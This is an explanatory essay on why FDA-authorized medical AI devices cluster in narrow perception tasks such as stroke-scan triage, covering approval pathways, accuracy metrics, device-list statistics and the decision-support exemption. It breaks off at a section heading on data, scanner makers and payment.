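# Why approved medical AI clusters in narrow perception tasks, and what that hides about evaluation

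## How medical AI is approved and what a correct answer means

Medical AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help diagnose, monitor or treat patients. In the United States, much of it counts as a medical device, and companies usually need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. The FDA keeps a public list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorized. Its radiology reviewers, who deal with medical images, handled 76.2% of the entries (Alshahrani, 2026, *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*). The list includes very little software that gives open-ended medical advice.

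Methinks CTA Stroke belongs to the large group. A Barcelona company makes it, and the FDA cleared it for sale in August 2025. The program checks a CT angiogram, a scan that shows the blood vessels of the head, for a blockage in one of the large arteries that feed the brain. If it finds signs of one, it alerts a specialist, and it does nothing else. According to the summary that accompanies the clearance letter from the FDA (2025), the company tested the program on 336 existing scans from hospitals that had supplied none of the program's training data. Two neuroradiologists, doctors who specialise in images of the brain, decided whether each scan showed a blockage, and a third voted when they disagreed. The company then counted how often the program matched the doctors.

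In a constructed example, someone messages a chatbot at eleven at night to say that their chest has felt tight since dinner and ask whether it can wait until morning. A tester could collect any number of such messages but would struggle to write the answer key. The message leaves out the person's age, whether they have had heart trouble before and whether the pain spreads to the arm, so a good reply might be a question. One careful doctor would tell the person to call an ambulance, another would ask two questions before deciding, and both replies are acceptable. A reply can also judge the urgency correctly but not mention it until the fourth paragraph. Any harm depends on what the person does next, which the transcript doesn't show.

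The FDA has dealt with a smaller version of this problem. Its order for a device that detects irregular heart rhythms listed the risk that users would rely too heavily on the result and fail to seek treatment despite acute symptoms. The order addresses that risk with labelling and human factors testing (studies of how people understand and operate the product). It addresses missed arrhythmias with clinical performance testing, among other measures. Counting the device's correct and incorrect results would not have shown whether users were failing to seek treatment because they relied on it too much.

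Flagging a blocked artery is a *perception task*, which means finding, outlining, measuring or classifying something in an image or signal. Advising on chest pain is an *open-ended judgment task*, which has many acceptable answers. Much medical software falls between these two extremes. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, sorts imaging software into five kinds that fall at different points on this range. Some programs outline a known structure, such as a chamber of the heart, some detect abnormalities, and some sharpen blurry images. The other two kinds are closer to open-ended judgment: programs that combine many features into a signature of a disease such as Alzheimer's, and programs that predict how a patient will fare. A radiologist could do the outlining and detecting by hand, but Hill argues that the disease signatures and predictions supply information no traditional reading of the scan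 would give.

### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Saying that the stroke software is easy to test because its task is "well defined" is imprecise, because that phrase can mean at least three things.

A task is *narrow* if the maker fixes its inputs and possible outputs in advance. It has an *agreed answer* if, for each case, qualified people would agree on the answer or a later test would establish it. It has a *countable outcome* if a researcher can count something that happens afterwards, to the patient or on the ward.

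The stroke software has all three, at least roughly, so it is a poor guide to which of them matters. Other products have only one or two. Image sharpening is narrow (a scan goes in and a scan comes out), but nobody can say which sharpened picture is correct. A medical school exam covers a huge field, but every multiple-choice question on it has an answer key, and a language model can pass one. Programs that predict outcomes can do without expert agreement because, as Hill notes, developers can train them on what later happened to patients instead of on labels drawn by experts.

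The chest-pain chatbot has a broad task and its answers have no single correct wording, but its outcomes can be counted. A researcher could follow many thousands of users and count the heart attack patients who reached the hospital late and the unnecessary trips to the emergency room. This would be slow and expensive, but it would still test the chatbot, so the lack of an agreed answer does not by itself make a product untestable.

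Some countable outcomes are also closer than others to what patients care about. One example is the alert time measured for ContaCT, an older program that does the same job as Methinks CTA Stroke. Innolitics' *ContaCT*, a page that reproduces the FDA's 2018 decision summary, gives the time from scan to alert for 44 patients whose blockages the program had correctly flagged. On average, a specialist was alerted after 58.7 minutes under usual care and 7.3 minutes with the program. The program's times came from a test run and the hospital's from old radiology reports, and only 85 of the 300 reports in the study recorded a time. The company did not measure whether patients recovered better. To connect faster alerts with better recovery, the FDA relied on published research showing that patients lose healthy life when stroke treatment is delayed.

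Manufacturers partly choose how narrow their devices are because, as Hill explains, the evidence regulators want depends on what the manufacturer claims the device can do. Methinks claims only that its program notifies a specialist, not that it diagnoses, and a radiologist still reads every scan as usual. The FDA relied on the same arrangement in its reasoning about ContaCT. If the program misses a blockage, the patient still gets the usual care, and if it raises a false alarm, a specialist loses a little time. A person using a chatbot doesn't have this safeguard, because no radiologist checks its answers.

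Users can also rely on software for more than its narrow claim covers. In a 2022 letter to health care providers, *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*, FDA warned that some of them might not know what artery-flagging software was for. It reminded them that an unflagged scan may still contain a blockage and that some programs do not cover every artery in the brain. A hospital that treats an unflagged scan as clear is using the software for a broader task than the one the maker tested.

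### The routes to market

A company with a new device first determines its class. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three. Class I devices have minimal potential for harm, Class II devices pose moderate risk, and Class III devices sustain life, are implanted or pose a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. All devices must meet *general controls*, such as registration, good manufacturing practice and honest labelling, unless a regulation exempts them. Class II devices may also have to meet *special controls*, which are conditions the FDA attaches to one type of device. FDA's *Regulatory Controls* gives performance standards and required premarket data as examples.

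To find the class, the company looks up its type of device in FDA's *Product Classification* database, where each type has a three-letter *product code*. Artery-flagging software falls under QAS. The QAS entry lists the class (II), the applicable regulation, the review panel (radiology) and the type of application to submit, all of which are set before anyone looks at the particular product.

The application for QAS is a *510(k)*. The applicant picks a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market, and argues that the new device is substantially equivalent to it in intended use, technology and, where needed, test results. If the FDA agrees, it clears the new device.

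Methinks chose ContaCT as its predicate. Its summary lists the same body part, type of scan and single output for both programs. One important difference is that Methinks CTA Stroke also looks for blockages in the M2 segment, smaller branches further along one of the brain's main arteries, which ContaCT does not cover. The company argued that this raised no different questions of safety or effectiveness, and the FDA cleared the device. The fuller test results, reproduced in Innolitics' *Methinks CTA Stroke*, include 25 scans with an M2 blockage, of which the program detected 23 (92%). The two it missed were, by calculation, the only misses in the whole study. The number of M2 scans is small, and the company tested the addition openly, but the clearance gives some idea of how much a program can differ from its predicate and still count as "equivalent".

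If a new device has no predicate, the law automatically puts it in class III, however harmless it is, as FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) explains. The company can then file a *De Novo* request, which asks the FDA to place the new type of device in class I or II instead, on the ground that general controls, with special controls if necessary, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. A company can make this request after failing to get a 510(k), or without seeking one first.

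Viz.ai submitted a De Novo request for ContaCT to the FDA in September 2017, and the FDA granted it by the following February. The grant allowed Viz.ai to sell ContaCT. According to FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, a grant also establishes a new regulation for the device type, and the product can then serve as a predicate for others. This allowed Methinks, seven years later, to claim equivalence to an existing device.

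The FDA's special controls for QAS require the maker to describe the algorithm's inputs and outputs, and to set its test protocol before running the test. The maker must show that the device "will provide effective triage", for instance by getting urgent scans to a specialist sooner. The test set must contain enough cases from important patient groups, and from different imaging conditions, to estimate performance in each. The maker must also report how well the software performs without a doctor's help. To write equivalent conditions for the chest-pain chatbot, someone would first have to decide what a correct reply is.

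If the FDA declines a De Novo request, the device stays in class III. The company can collect more data and ask again, or it can apply for *premarket approval*, the most demanding route and the normal one for high-risk devices. An applicant for premarket approval cannot rely on equivalence to an older product and must supply valid scientific evidence that its own device is safe and effective for the intended use.

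Strictly speaking, the FDA clears a 510(k), grants a De Novo request, and approves only a premarket approval application. In everyday speech, people call all three "approval", but the neutral term is *authorization*.

### Counting right and wrong answers

The doctors' verdicts in the Methinks study are a *reference standard*, the answer against which a tester scores a device. Machine-learning writers call it ground truth, which makes it sound firmer than it is. Experts sometimes disagree, which is why the study had a third neuroradiologist. A reference standard can also include a judgment about what a hospital ought to do. In the ContaCT study, the readers decided whether a scan had features consistent with a blockage "and thus required further review".

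With a reference standard in hand, every scan falls into one of four boxes. The Methinks summary gives percentages, and these counts follow from them:

| | Program sent an alert | Program sent no alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors saw a blockage | 108 true positives | 2 false negatives | 110 |
| Doctors saw no blockage | 19 false positives | 207 true negatives | 226 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of real blockages that the program flagged, here 108 of 110, or 98.2%. *Specificity* is the share of blockage-free scans that it did not flag, here 207 of 226, or 91.6%.

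The chance that an alert is right depends on how common blockages are, as well as on the program's sensitivity and specificity. In this study, a third of the scans had blockages, and 108 of 127 alerts were right, about 85%. At a hospital where only one scan in ten has a blockage, a program with the same sensitivity and specificity would send about 98 correct alerts and 76 false ones per 1,000 scans, so only 56% of alerts would be right.

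Specificity also depends on which patients without the target condition the test includes. The Methinks program's specificity was 96.3% on scans with no other abnormality, but 74.1% on 27 scans where an artery had narrowed by more than half without being blocked. A company could raise its reported specificity by including more of the easier scans.

Most such programs produce a score and then apply a cut-off. ContaCT measures how far the dye-filled part of an artery extends and sends an alert if the length is below 60 millimetres. A longer cut-off would catch more blockages but raise more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible cut-off gives the receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve. The *area under the ROC curve* summarises it in one number, the probability that the program ranks a randomly chosen scan with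 a blockage as more suspicious than a randomly chosen scan without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ContaCT scored 0.91. But a hospital runs a program at a single cut-off, and two programs with the same area can make quite different mistakes at the cut-offs hospitals use.

Choosing the cut-off means weighing one kind of error against another. A tester could reduce the chatbot's answers to the same true and false positives and negatives by scoring only whether it tells people to seek care tonight. A chatbot that sent everyone to the emergency room would then have a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. Someone still has to decide how many unnecessary emergency visits are acceptable to catch one heart attack early, and which people in the test should have gone.

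For the stroke software, neuroradiologists could write that answer key before the test began. Does the approval process favour products for which someone can write a key in advance, or are there other reasons why so many devices on the FDA's list are for imaging? If the process does favour these products, what can we learn from the list about AI that was never reviewed?

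## What the lists of approved devices show

The FDA's list had 1,614 entries when Alshahrani copied it in October 2026, with decisions dating from September 1995 to June 2026. The radiology panel, one of the FDA's specialty review groups, handled 1,230 of them, the cardiovascular panel 154 (9.5%) and the neurology panel 73 (4.5%). Of all the entries, 1,553 (96.2%) came through the 510(k) route, 40 through De Novo grants and 21 through premarket approval.

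Each entry records one decision, so a product can have several entries. A software update that gets a new clearance, for example, is listed separately. Aidoc, which makes software that flags urgent scans, has 35 entries but only six product names. Alshahrani merged entries that shared a manufacturer and device name, which left 1,195 devices. Radiology's share fell only slightly, to 73.5%, so repeat clearances don't explain its lead.

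Radiology did not always have this lead:

| Period | Entries | Radiology | All other panels | Radiology share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2015 | 42 | 15 | 27 | 35.7% |
| 2016–2019 | 190 | 118 | 72 | 62.1% |
| 2020–2022 | 405 | 347 | 58 | 85.7% |
| January 2023–June 2026 | 977 | 750 | 227 | 76.8% |

In the first period, much of the rest was laboratory equipment, such as blood and toxicology analysers. The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are more informative than totals. Outside radiology, the FDA authorized about 18 devices a year in 2016–2019, about 19 a year in 2020–2022 and about 65 a year since then. In radiology, it authorized about 30 a year, then 116, then 214. Radiology's share peaked in 2020–2022 because its authorizations rose sharply while those in other specialties barely changed. Its share has fallen since because authorizations in the other specialties have grown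 faster.

Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, correctly call the drop in radiology's share after 2022 the first significant decline on record. But it's easy to read too much into the drop, because radiology's share of all AI devices authorized before 2023 was 75.4%, slightly lower than its share since.

Alshahrani names the main areas of growth outside radiology since 2023: 21 surgical navigation and robotic guidance systems, 20 programs that analyse electrocardiograms or map the heart's electrical activity, 16 that spot polyps during a colonoscopy, 14 that read brain waves or sleep recordings, 11 home tests for sleep apnoea and four that analyse lung sounds. Apart from the surgical systems, all of these perform perception tasks, because they find or measure something in a video, a sound or an electrical signal.

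### A review panel is not a task

The panel shows which FDA specialists reviewed a product, but not what the software does. The "radiology" panel covers some very different functions.

On the list, 399 entries (24.7%) have product codes for imaging equipment, mainly ultrasound machines, CT scanners and MRI scanners. The AI in these machines typically reconstructs the picture from raw measurements, removes noise, helps position the patient, picks the scan settings or takes measurements. It gives no diagnosis of its own. If the radiology panel reviewed all 399, they make up about a third of its entries. Seven large manufacturers hold 288 of the 399. According to Lee and Youn, 93.0% of the authorizations held by large, long-established companies were in radiology, compared with 71.8% for start-ups.

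These machines don't fit well with any explanation that says the FDA authorizes AI whose answers experts can agree on, because much of what they do is like image sharpening, a narrow task with no set of correct answers to check the output against.

Product codes are a crude guide, though. Alshahrani did not examine each device, and some entries under the ultrasound codes are software accessories. To find out what the AI does, someone has to read the FDA's public summaries. Singh, Bapna and colleagues (2025), in *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices*, built a classification from 1,016 authorizations. According to Carey, in *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices*, these came to 736 unique devices. Freyer, Buch and colleagues (2026), in *The landscape of artificial intelligence-enabled medical devices*, give this breakdown of the results:

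| What the AI does | Share of devices |
|---|---|
| Measures or locates a feature, for example by outlining an organ and calculating its volume | 58.0% |
| Triage: sends a yes-or-no alert so that a clinician looks at the case sooner | 11.4% |
| Improves an image | 11.4% |
| Diagnosis: scores the whole case for a particular disease | 6.4% |
| Detection: marks suspicious regions or stretches of time | 6.1% |
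| Both detection and diagnosis | 5.4% |
| Prediction: estimates the risk of a future event | 1.5% |

The rows other than image improvement and prediction add up to about 87%. Nearly all of the devices in those rows work on images or signals, so that is a fair estimate of the share of perception tasks on the list as it stood in 2024. This estimate could be off by a few points. Carey's figures for the same study imply that measuring and locating account for about 56% of devices, not 58%.

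"Perception" describes the list better than "radiology" does, but the typical device does a simpler job than the phrase "medical AI" might suggest. Software that detects or diagnoses a disease makes up about 18% of the list. Most of the rest takes measurements that a technician could often make manually.

Image improvement accounts for a much smaller share here than imaging equipment does in Alshahrani's count. The most likely reason is that the AI in many scanners takes measurements, which Singh and colleagues would put in the top row. The two counts also cover different years and treat repeat clearances differently.

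### How alerts became "decision support"

Another classification seems to contradict this. In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) sorted the 1,357 entries they found on the FDA's list in January 2026 into five groups by function: image and signal interpretation (57.5%), clinical decision support and prediction (28.0%), treatment planning (7.7%), measurement (5.7%) and workflow (1.1%). *Clinical decision support* usually means software that gives information or recommendations to help someone make a medical decision, so on a quick reading, more than a quarter of the list appears to help doctors decide what to do.

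Rowe and colleagues classified a device as decision support if its main output was an alert, a notification, a risk score or a prediction. This category includes programs that flag urgent scans, such as ContaCT, and programs that detect an irregular heartbeat and send a notification. Including the heartbeat programs helps explain why 109 of the 130 cardiovascular entries are in this group. Another 179 entries in the group came from radiology.

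The interpretation group is just as loosely defined. It includes AI that reconstructs images, although a program that removes noise from a scan does not interpret it. It also includes software that outlines organs, which Singh and colleagues count as measuring or locating.

None of this is a mistake by Rowe and colleagues. Two of them coded the devices independently and agreed on 96.3% of the American and Australian listings, so the rules were clear enough to apply. But the team sorted devices by the form of the output, and an alert about a blocked artery has the same form whether the software made a difficult judgment or measured the length of a vessel. So the 28.0% figure is poor evidence that the FDA has authorized much open-ended judgment.

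Predictive devices are a more serious exception to the perception label, though they make up only a small part of the whole list. They are much more common in intensive care. Freyer and colleagues found 36 AI products for intensive care on sale in the United States or the European Union, of which 13 make predictions and 9 work mainly from electronic health records. One of the products, Sepsis ImmunoScore, uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within 24 hours. The FDA authorized it through its De Novo pathway in 2024.

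Sepsis ImmunoScore is still narrow, because its maker fixed its inputs and outputs, even though it does not read scans and its estimates are checked against patient outcomes rather than experts' verdicts. Of the three properties that the stroke software combines, narrowness is the most common on the list. The scanners, alerts and risk scores are all narrow, but fewer of them have an answer that experts can agree on beforehand.

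### Australia, China and Europe

Radiology also dominates Australia's list of AI devices, but less than it does the American one, so American procedure may explain only part of the tilt towards radiology. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, first published its list in 2025, and Rowe and colleagues counted 125 listings in January 2026. Radiology accounted for 60.8% of them, compared with 76.5% of the American entries on the same date. By function, 38.4% of the Australian listings interpret images or signals, 20.8% measure, 16.8% help plan treatment, 16.0% are decision support in the broad sense above, and 8.0% manage workflow.

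Part of the difference comes from how the two agencies make their lists. One fifth of the Australian listings are low-risk devices whose makers declare their own compliance with the rules. In the United States, most devices in the lowest risk class need no premarket review. The FDA builds its list from review documents, so these exempt devices cannot appear on it. Rowe and colleagues think this explains some of Australia's larger share of workflow software. An Australian entry can also cover several models of a product, whereas the FDA adds a line for each decision. Merging repeats hardly changes the gap in the radiology share, which is then 74.1% against 60.2%.

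The Australian list is partly a sample of products that regulators elsewhere had already approved, so it is not an independent test. Of its 125 listings, 71 have a match on the FDA's list, and the FDA decided first on 56 of those. The Australian regulator can also accept approval by comparable overseas regulators as evidence.

China's figures are probably more useful here because the country has its own regulator and rules. *Approval of AI-Based Medical Devices in China From 2020 to 2025* counts 154 devices, of which 106 (68.8%) were for radiology, 16 for cardiology, and nine each for ophthalmology and gastroenterology. The radiology share is lower than in the United States but still large, which makes it hard to attribute the whole pattern to the FDA.

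Europe has no comparable count. Freyer and colleagues found no device-level EU dataset covering all specialties, so they searched the web and manufacturers' sites for intensive-care products. The EU's official database, EUDAMED, was still under development when Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) reviewed 20 regulators' databases in *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*. Most of those databases did not mark which devices use AI, and the British register did not even give device names. Dutch researchers keep a tally of AI products with a CE mark, the sign that a product may be sold in Europe. It began with 100 products in 2020 and now runs to March 2023, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI*. The tally includes only radiology products, so it can't be used to calculate radiology's share of all CE-marked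 AI products.

### What is nearly or wholly missing

Golshani and Joseph (2026), in *Three Decades of Food and Drug Administration Authorizations*, found no entries under a psychiatry or behavioural health panel through the end of 2025. Alshahrani's count, which runs six months longer, has none either. It has ten entries in pathology, five in obstetrics and gynaecology, and one each in immunology and ear, nose and throat medicine.

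Although no devices are listed under psychiatry, Golshani and Joseph point out that mental health tools may be listed under other panels, as sleep devices are under anaesthesiology. In *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications*, Zapotoczny, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found that neurology has an unusually large share of devices for children, and they suggest that products for conditions such as autism may be part of the reason. So the list may well contain some behavioural health software, but finding out how much would take a search by condition rather than by panel.

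Few device labels mention children. Of the 952 entries that Zapotoczny and colleagues examined, 42 had labels that specifically included patients aged 17 or under, and only five distinct products were exclusively for children. Another 102 had general labels such as "all ages", and 565 did not mention age. A hospital can't tell from most of these labels whether the maker considered children.

Software that works from a patient's records is also rare. Carey reports only three such devices among the 736 that Singh and colleagues classified, and these used tables of treatments and vital signs, not doctors' notes. More than 100 of the 736 used AI to generate data, such as a cleaner image, but none of them involved a language model at that time.

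None of these classifications has a category for open-ended advice. Rowe and colleagues placed all 1,357 American entries without needing one, which is consistent with the list containing very little such advice. It isn't proof, because people sorting products into five categories will usually find one for each product. When Freyer and colleagues applied Singh's scheme to European products, they had to add categories for two platforms that coordinate other software.

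### What the list cannot tell us

The FDA compiles its list mainly by searching its public summaries and device classifications for AI-related terms. It does not test every device on the market for AI, and FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* warns that the list is not comprehensive. A device described as "an algorithm" might be left out, while a competitor's similar device is included because its description uses AI-related terms. Ong and colleagues could not determine the FDA's criteria for inclusion, and the documents behind some entries made them doubt that those devices belonged on the list.

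The FDA's method for compiling the list has also changed. When the list had 950 devices, the agency was drawing on manufacturers' own materials as well, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. It now encourages companies to mention AI in their summaries, partly so that it can mark products that contain language models. Some of the list's growth could therefore come from companies describing the same kind of software differently. This probably explains little of the rise from 18 authorizations in 2016 to 335 in 2025, but it could matter for small specialties, where a few entries change the trend.

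Recent counts are also provisional. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, noted that the FDA had gone more than nine months without updating the list. Rowe and colleagues found 1,357 entries on 5 January 2026, and when Lee and Youn downloaded the list on 1 March they found 1,430 decisions dated 2025 or earlier. Late additions would explain the difference. If a specialty appears to have stalled in the latest figures, the cause may only be a backlog in updating the list.

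Even a complete list would count approvals, not use. A program used in a thousand hospitals and one that nobody bought each get one entry. Papnet, which the FDA approved in 1995, is still listed although it is no longer on the market. The entries also don't show how good the evidence for each approval was.

The list's most serious gap is that it leaves out everything that did not end in authorization. This includes products the FDA refused, applications that companies withdrew, and products that nobody submitted, whether because the maker expected a refusal, ran out of money or never thought of the product as a medical device. The list also leaves out software that needs no authorization. Freyer and colleagues give as examples tools that hospitals build for their own use, purely administrative programs and many kinds of decision support.

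The list doesn't show how many products companies submitted, so it can't show whether the FDA favours radiology. For that, we would need to know how many radiology products companies submitted and what fraction the FDA accepted, and the same for psychiatry or general practice. Radiology could fill three quarters of the 1,614 entries because the FDA accepts its products more readily, or because companies submit about three times as many of them as of everything else combined.

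## Why the lists look this way: law, precedent, data and payment

Even without figures on submissions, the FDA's list offers some clues, because the possible causes of the clustering should leave different traces in it.

If approval favours tasks with an agreed answer, software for those tasks should be approved in any specialty, and software for other tasks should be rare even where the law requires its maker to apply. If the law explains the pattern, the missing products should be ones that need no authorization. If precedent explains it, clearances should cluster around a few early grants. If a shortage of data explains it, a specialty should lag until it digitizes its records. If scanner makers account for radiology's lead, that lead should shrink when we exclude their products. If payment matters most, submissions should rise where insurers start paying.

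### Software that does not have to apply

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o)(1)(E) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section takes some clinical decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device. The agency sets out its current reading in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January, which replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these conditions:

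1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results, discharge summaries or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient.

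The condition on images and signals alone disqualifies most of the software on the FDA's list. A CT scan counts as a medical image, and so does an ordinary photograph if the software analyses it for a medical purpose. A *pattern* means repeated measurements, such as the readings from a continuous glucose monitor, whereas a single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information. The FDA accepts that the two lie on a continuum, and in one of its examples, software that reads just five consecutive heartbeat intervals counts as a device.

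Some of the FDA's examples come in pairs that differ only in the input. Software can take a radiologist's written findings and draft a summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, and the FDA does not require authorization as long as a professional reviews and finalises the text. If the same software analyses the image to produce the findings, the FDA regulates it as a device. Two products could produce the same sentence about the same patient, and only the one that analysed the scan would need authorization. This rule would tilt the list towards imaging even if FDA reviewers had no preference for it.

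The conditions on recommendations and independent review also sort software partly by whether it gives a single answer. The FDA counts a list of treatment options, ranked or not, as support for a doctor. It does not count a specific diagnosis or directive as support, so software that gives one generally remains a device. Software with one checkable output is therefore more likely to need authorization than software that offers several acceptable courses of action. The statute is part of the reason the FDA's list is full of single-answer products.

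The FDA also considers urgency, because it assumes that a clinician in a hurry has no time to review the software's reasoning and will rely on its suggestion, a tendency known as *automation bias*. It does not intend to enforce its rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, but the rules apply if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. They also apply to software that searches patient information for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm, which is consistent with the De Novo grant for Sepsis ImmunoScore.

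Whether software counts as a device can also depend on what it shows the doctor. In one FDA example, software ranks chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports and the basis for the ranking. Another program ranks depression treatments in much the same way, but it counts as a device because it does not supply the full reports or identify the studies that best match the patient. The FDA does not review the exempt program before sale, so the safeguard is the doctor's own reading of the evidence.

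The January 2026 revision loosened the rule on single answers. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that under the 2022 version, software that gave one specific output instead of a list was a device. The FDA still holds that a specific output fails the condition, but it no longer intends to enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. FDA Law Blog finds the change "a bit confusing", and lawyers disagree about how big it is. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* describes a significant shift, and also cites the FDA's withdrawal of its guidance on the clinical evaluation of software on 7 January. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulation, because the agency kept many of its existing policies.

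The revision came too late to affect most of the list, which ends in June 2026. Under the 2022 version, the FDA regarded text software that gave a clinician a single recommendation as a device, so some of these products should have appeared on the list if companies were building and submitting them. Yet only three of the devices that Singh and colleagues classified, in a sample that runs into 2024, work from patient records. The exemption doesn't fully explain why there are so few, although some makers may have avoided review by changing their single recommendation to a list of options.

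The exemption also can't explain why radiology authorizations rose from about 30 a year to 214. Exempting text software from review leaves fewer other products on the list, but it doesn't add any imaging software. The exemption doesn't apply in China, where radiology dominates too.

The exemption could still greatly affect radiology's *share*. The FDA would have to add 846 products from other specialties for radiology to fall to half of the American list. There may be that many exempt products or far fewer, and they can't be counted from the list.

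### Advice to patients

The exemption covers only software for professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device, and the FDA gives the example of a program that calculates insulin doses for people with diabetes. A company that sold the chest-pain chatbot as a medical adviser would therefore be selling a device.

Some consumer health software avoids review because it counts as a wellness product. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), issued on 6 January, covers low-risk products that their makers intend only for general wellness. The statute itself excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. If the maker links healthy habits to a chronic disease, the exemption is at the FDA's discretion, according to a table in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*.

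Whether the policy covers a product therefore depends heavily on what its maker claims. The maker of an app that records sleep, work and exercise can claim that these habits may help people live well with anxiety. If the maker claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer covers it. A wearable sensor can estimate blood pressure for wellness purposes and suggest that the user see a professional, as long as it does not name a disease or call the reading abnormal. The FDA warns that falling under the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

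General chatbots mostly escape device regulation for a different reason. The legal definition of a device depends on intended use, and their makers offer them for almost any purpose. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were outside the FDA's purview. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told the site that the FDA had not yet authorized any device that uses generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). The month before, the FDA (2026) had asked for comments on how to regulate such devices.

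Device companies can also choose features that stay outside the rules. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative AI to its over-the-counter products in 2024 to give users personalised wellness recommendations, and said this required no submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said many companies are sticking to products such as administrative tools until the FDA clarifies its requirements, because nobody wants to go first.

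Putting the legal question and the answer-key question together gives four kinds of software:

| | Usually one agreed answer | Many acceptable answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Needs authorization** | Flagging an urgent scan (86 entries under one product code) | Medical advice to patients (almost none on the list) |
| **Can be exempt** | Warning a doctor about a drug interaction | Ranking treatment options for a doctor |

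The FDA doesn't review exempt software, so the absence of that software from the list is not evidence of what the agency prefers. For example, a tester can look up the correct answers for drug-interaction warnings, but they are still not on the list because the law exempts them.

Software that flags scans and software that gives patients medical advice both need authorization, but only the scan-flagging software has appeared in any number. We would expect this if agreed answers make approval more likely. But the makers of general chatbots can offer much the same advice without claiming a medical purpose, so the gap may reflect claims that companies avoided making rather than products that the FDA refused. The two kinds of software also differ in their access to predicates, data and payment.

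### How one grant opened a route

The FDA granted a De Novo request (DEN170073) for ContaCT, the stroke-alert software that Viz.ai brought to market in 2018. Alshahrani reports another 85 clearances under the same product code by June 2026, from 27 groups of manufacturers.

Later companies had a predicate and could see from its special controls what evidence they would need, so their applications were much easier to plan. A company choosing between another scan alert and the first chatbot for chest pain therefore has a good reason to build the alert, even if both products would work equally well.

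Of the 40 De Novo grants on the list, 22 led to a total of 181 later clearances, and the ContaCT grant accounts for nearly half of these. The next highest counts were for software that helps diagnose breast lesions on MRI scans (21), polyp detectors for colonoscopy (19) and wrist-fracture detectors (9). Precedent seems to matter outside radiology as well. The FDA granted the polyp detector's De Novo request in 2021, and such systems make up 16 of the 22 entries that the gastroenterology and urology panel has handled since the start of 2023.

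Still, these grants don't explain much of radiology's lead. Without the 85 clearances that followed ContaCT, radiology's share of the list would fall only from 76.2% to 74.9%. In total, 181 clearances followed the De Novo grants, or 11.7% of the list's 510(k) clearances. Two product codes for general image-processing software hold 466 entries between them, and neither began with a De Novo grant on the list.

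In *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices*, Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third of the devices originated from products without AI. Specialties with plenty of ordinary software on the market therefore had a head start in AI, because a company could present a new AI program as equivalent to an older program without AI.

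Radiology companies seem to find predicates more easily. Only 1.5% of radiology entries came through De Novo grants or premarket approval, compared with 11.2% of the others. Alshahrani found that this difference persisted after adjusting for the period, and suggests that radiology's early start, with a mammography system in 1998, gave later companies a larger pool of predicates. This remains a plausible guess, because the list doesn't record which companies looked for a predicate and failed to find one.

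The chains also show how loosely a new device can resemble the original. *Beyond the Black Box* (Youssef, Fronk and colleagues, 2024) traced the predicates of 98 radiology programs that triage, detect or diagnose. All 67 triage programs led back to ContaCT. The 25 programs with a diagnostic function led back to QuantX, which assesses breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, which detects wrist fractures. Transpara, which finds breast lesions on mammograms, used OsteoDetect as its predicate and then became the most common predicate for later breast software. The manufacturer of one program that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound claimed it was equivalent to a program for breast ultrasound.

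Software for detecting broken wrists and software for detecting breast tumours are tested in similar ways, though the conditions have little in common medically. In both cases, the program marks something suspicious and the tester compares its marks with a reference standard. Muehlematter and colleagues found that tasks often changed along the chains of predicate devices, especially in radiology, and considered this a safety concern.

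This makes precedent hard to separate from a preference for tasks with agreed answers. If the FDA accepted ContaCT partly because neuroradiologists could write an answer key for it, the later clearances reflect that same decision. So the 86 entries under this product code are much weaker evidence of such a preference than 86 independent decisions would be.

### Data, scanner makers and payment

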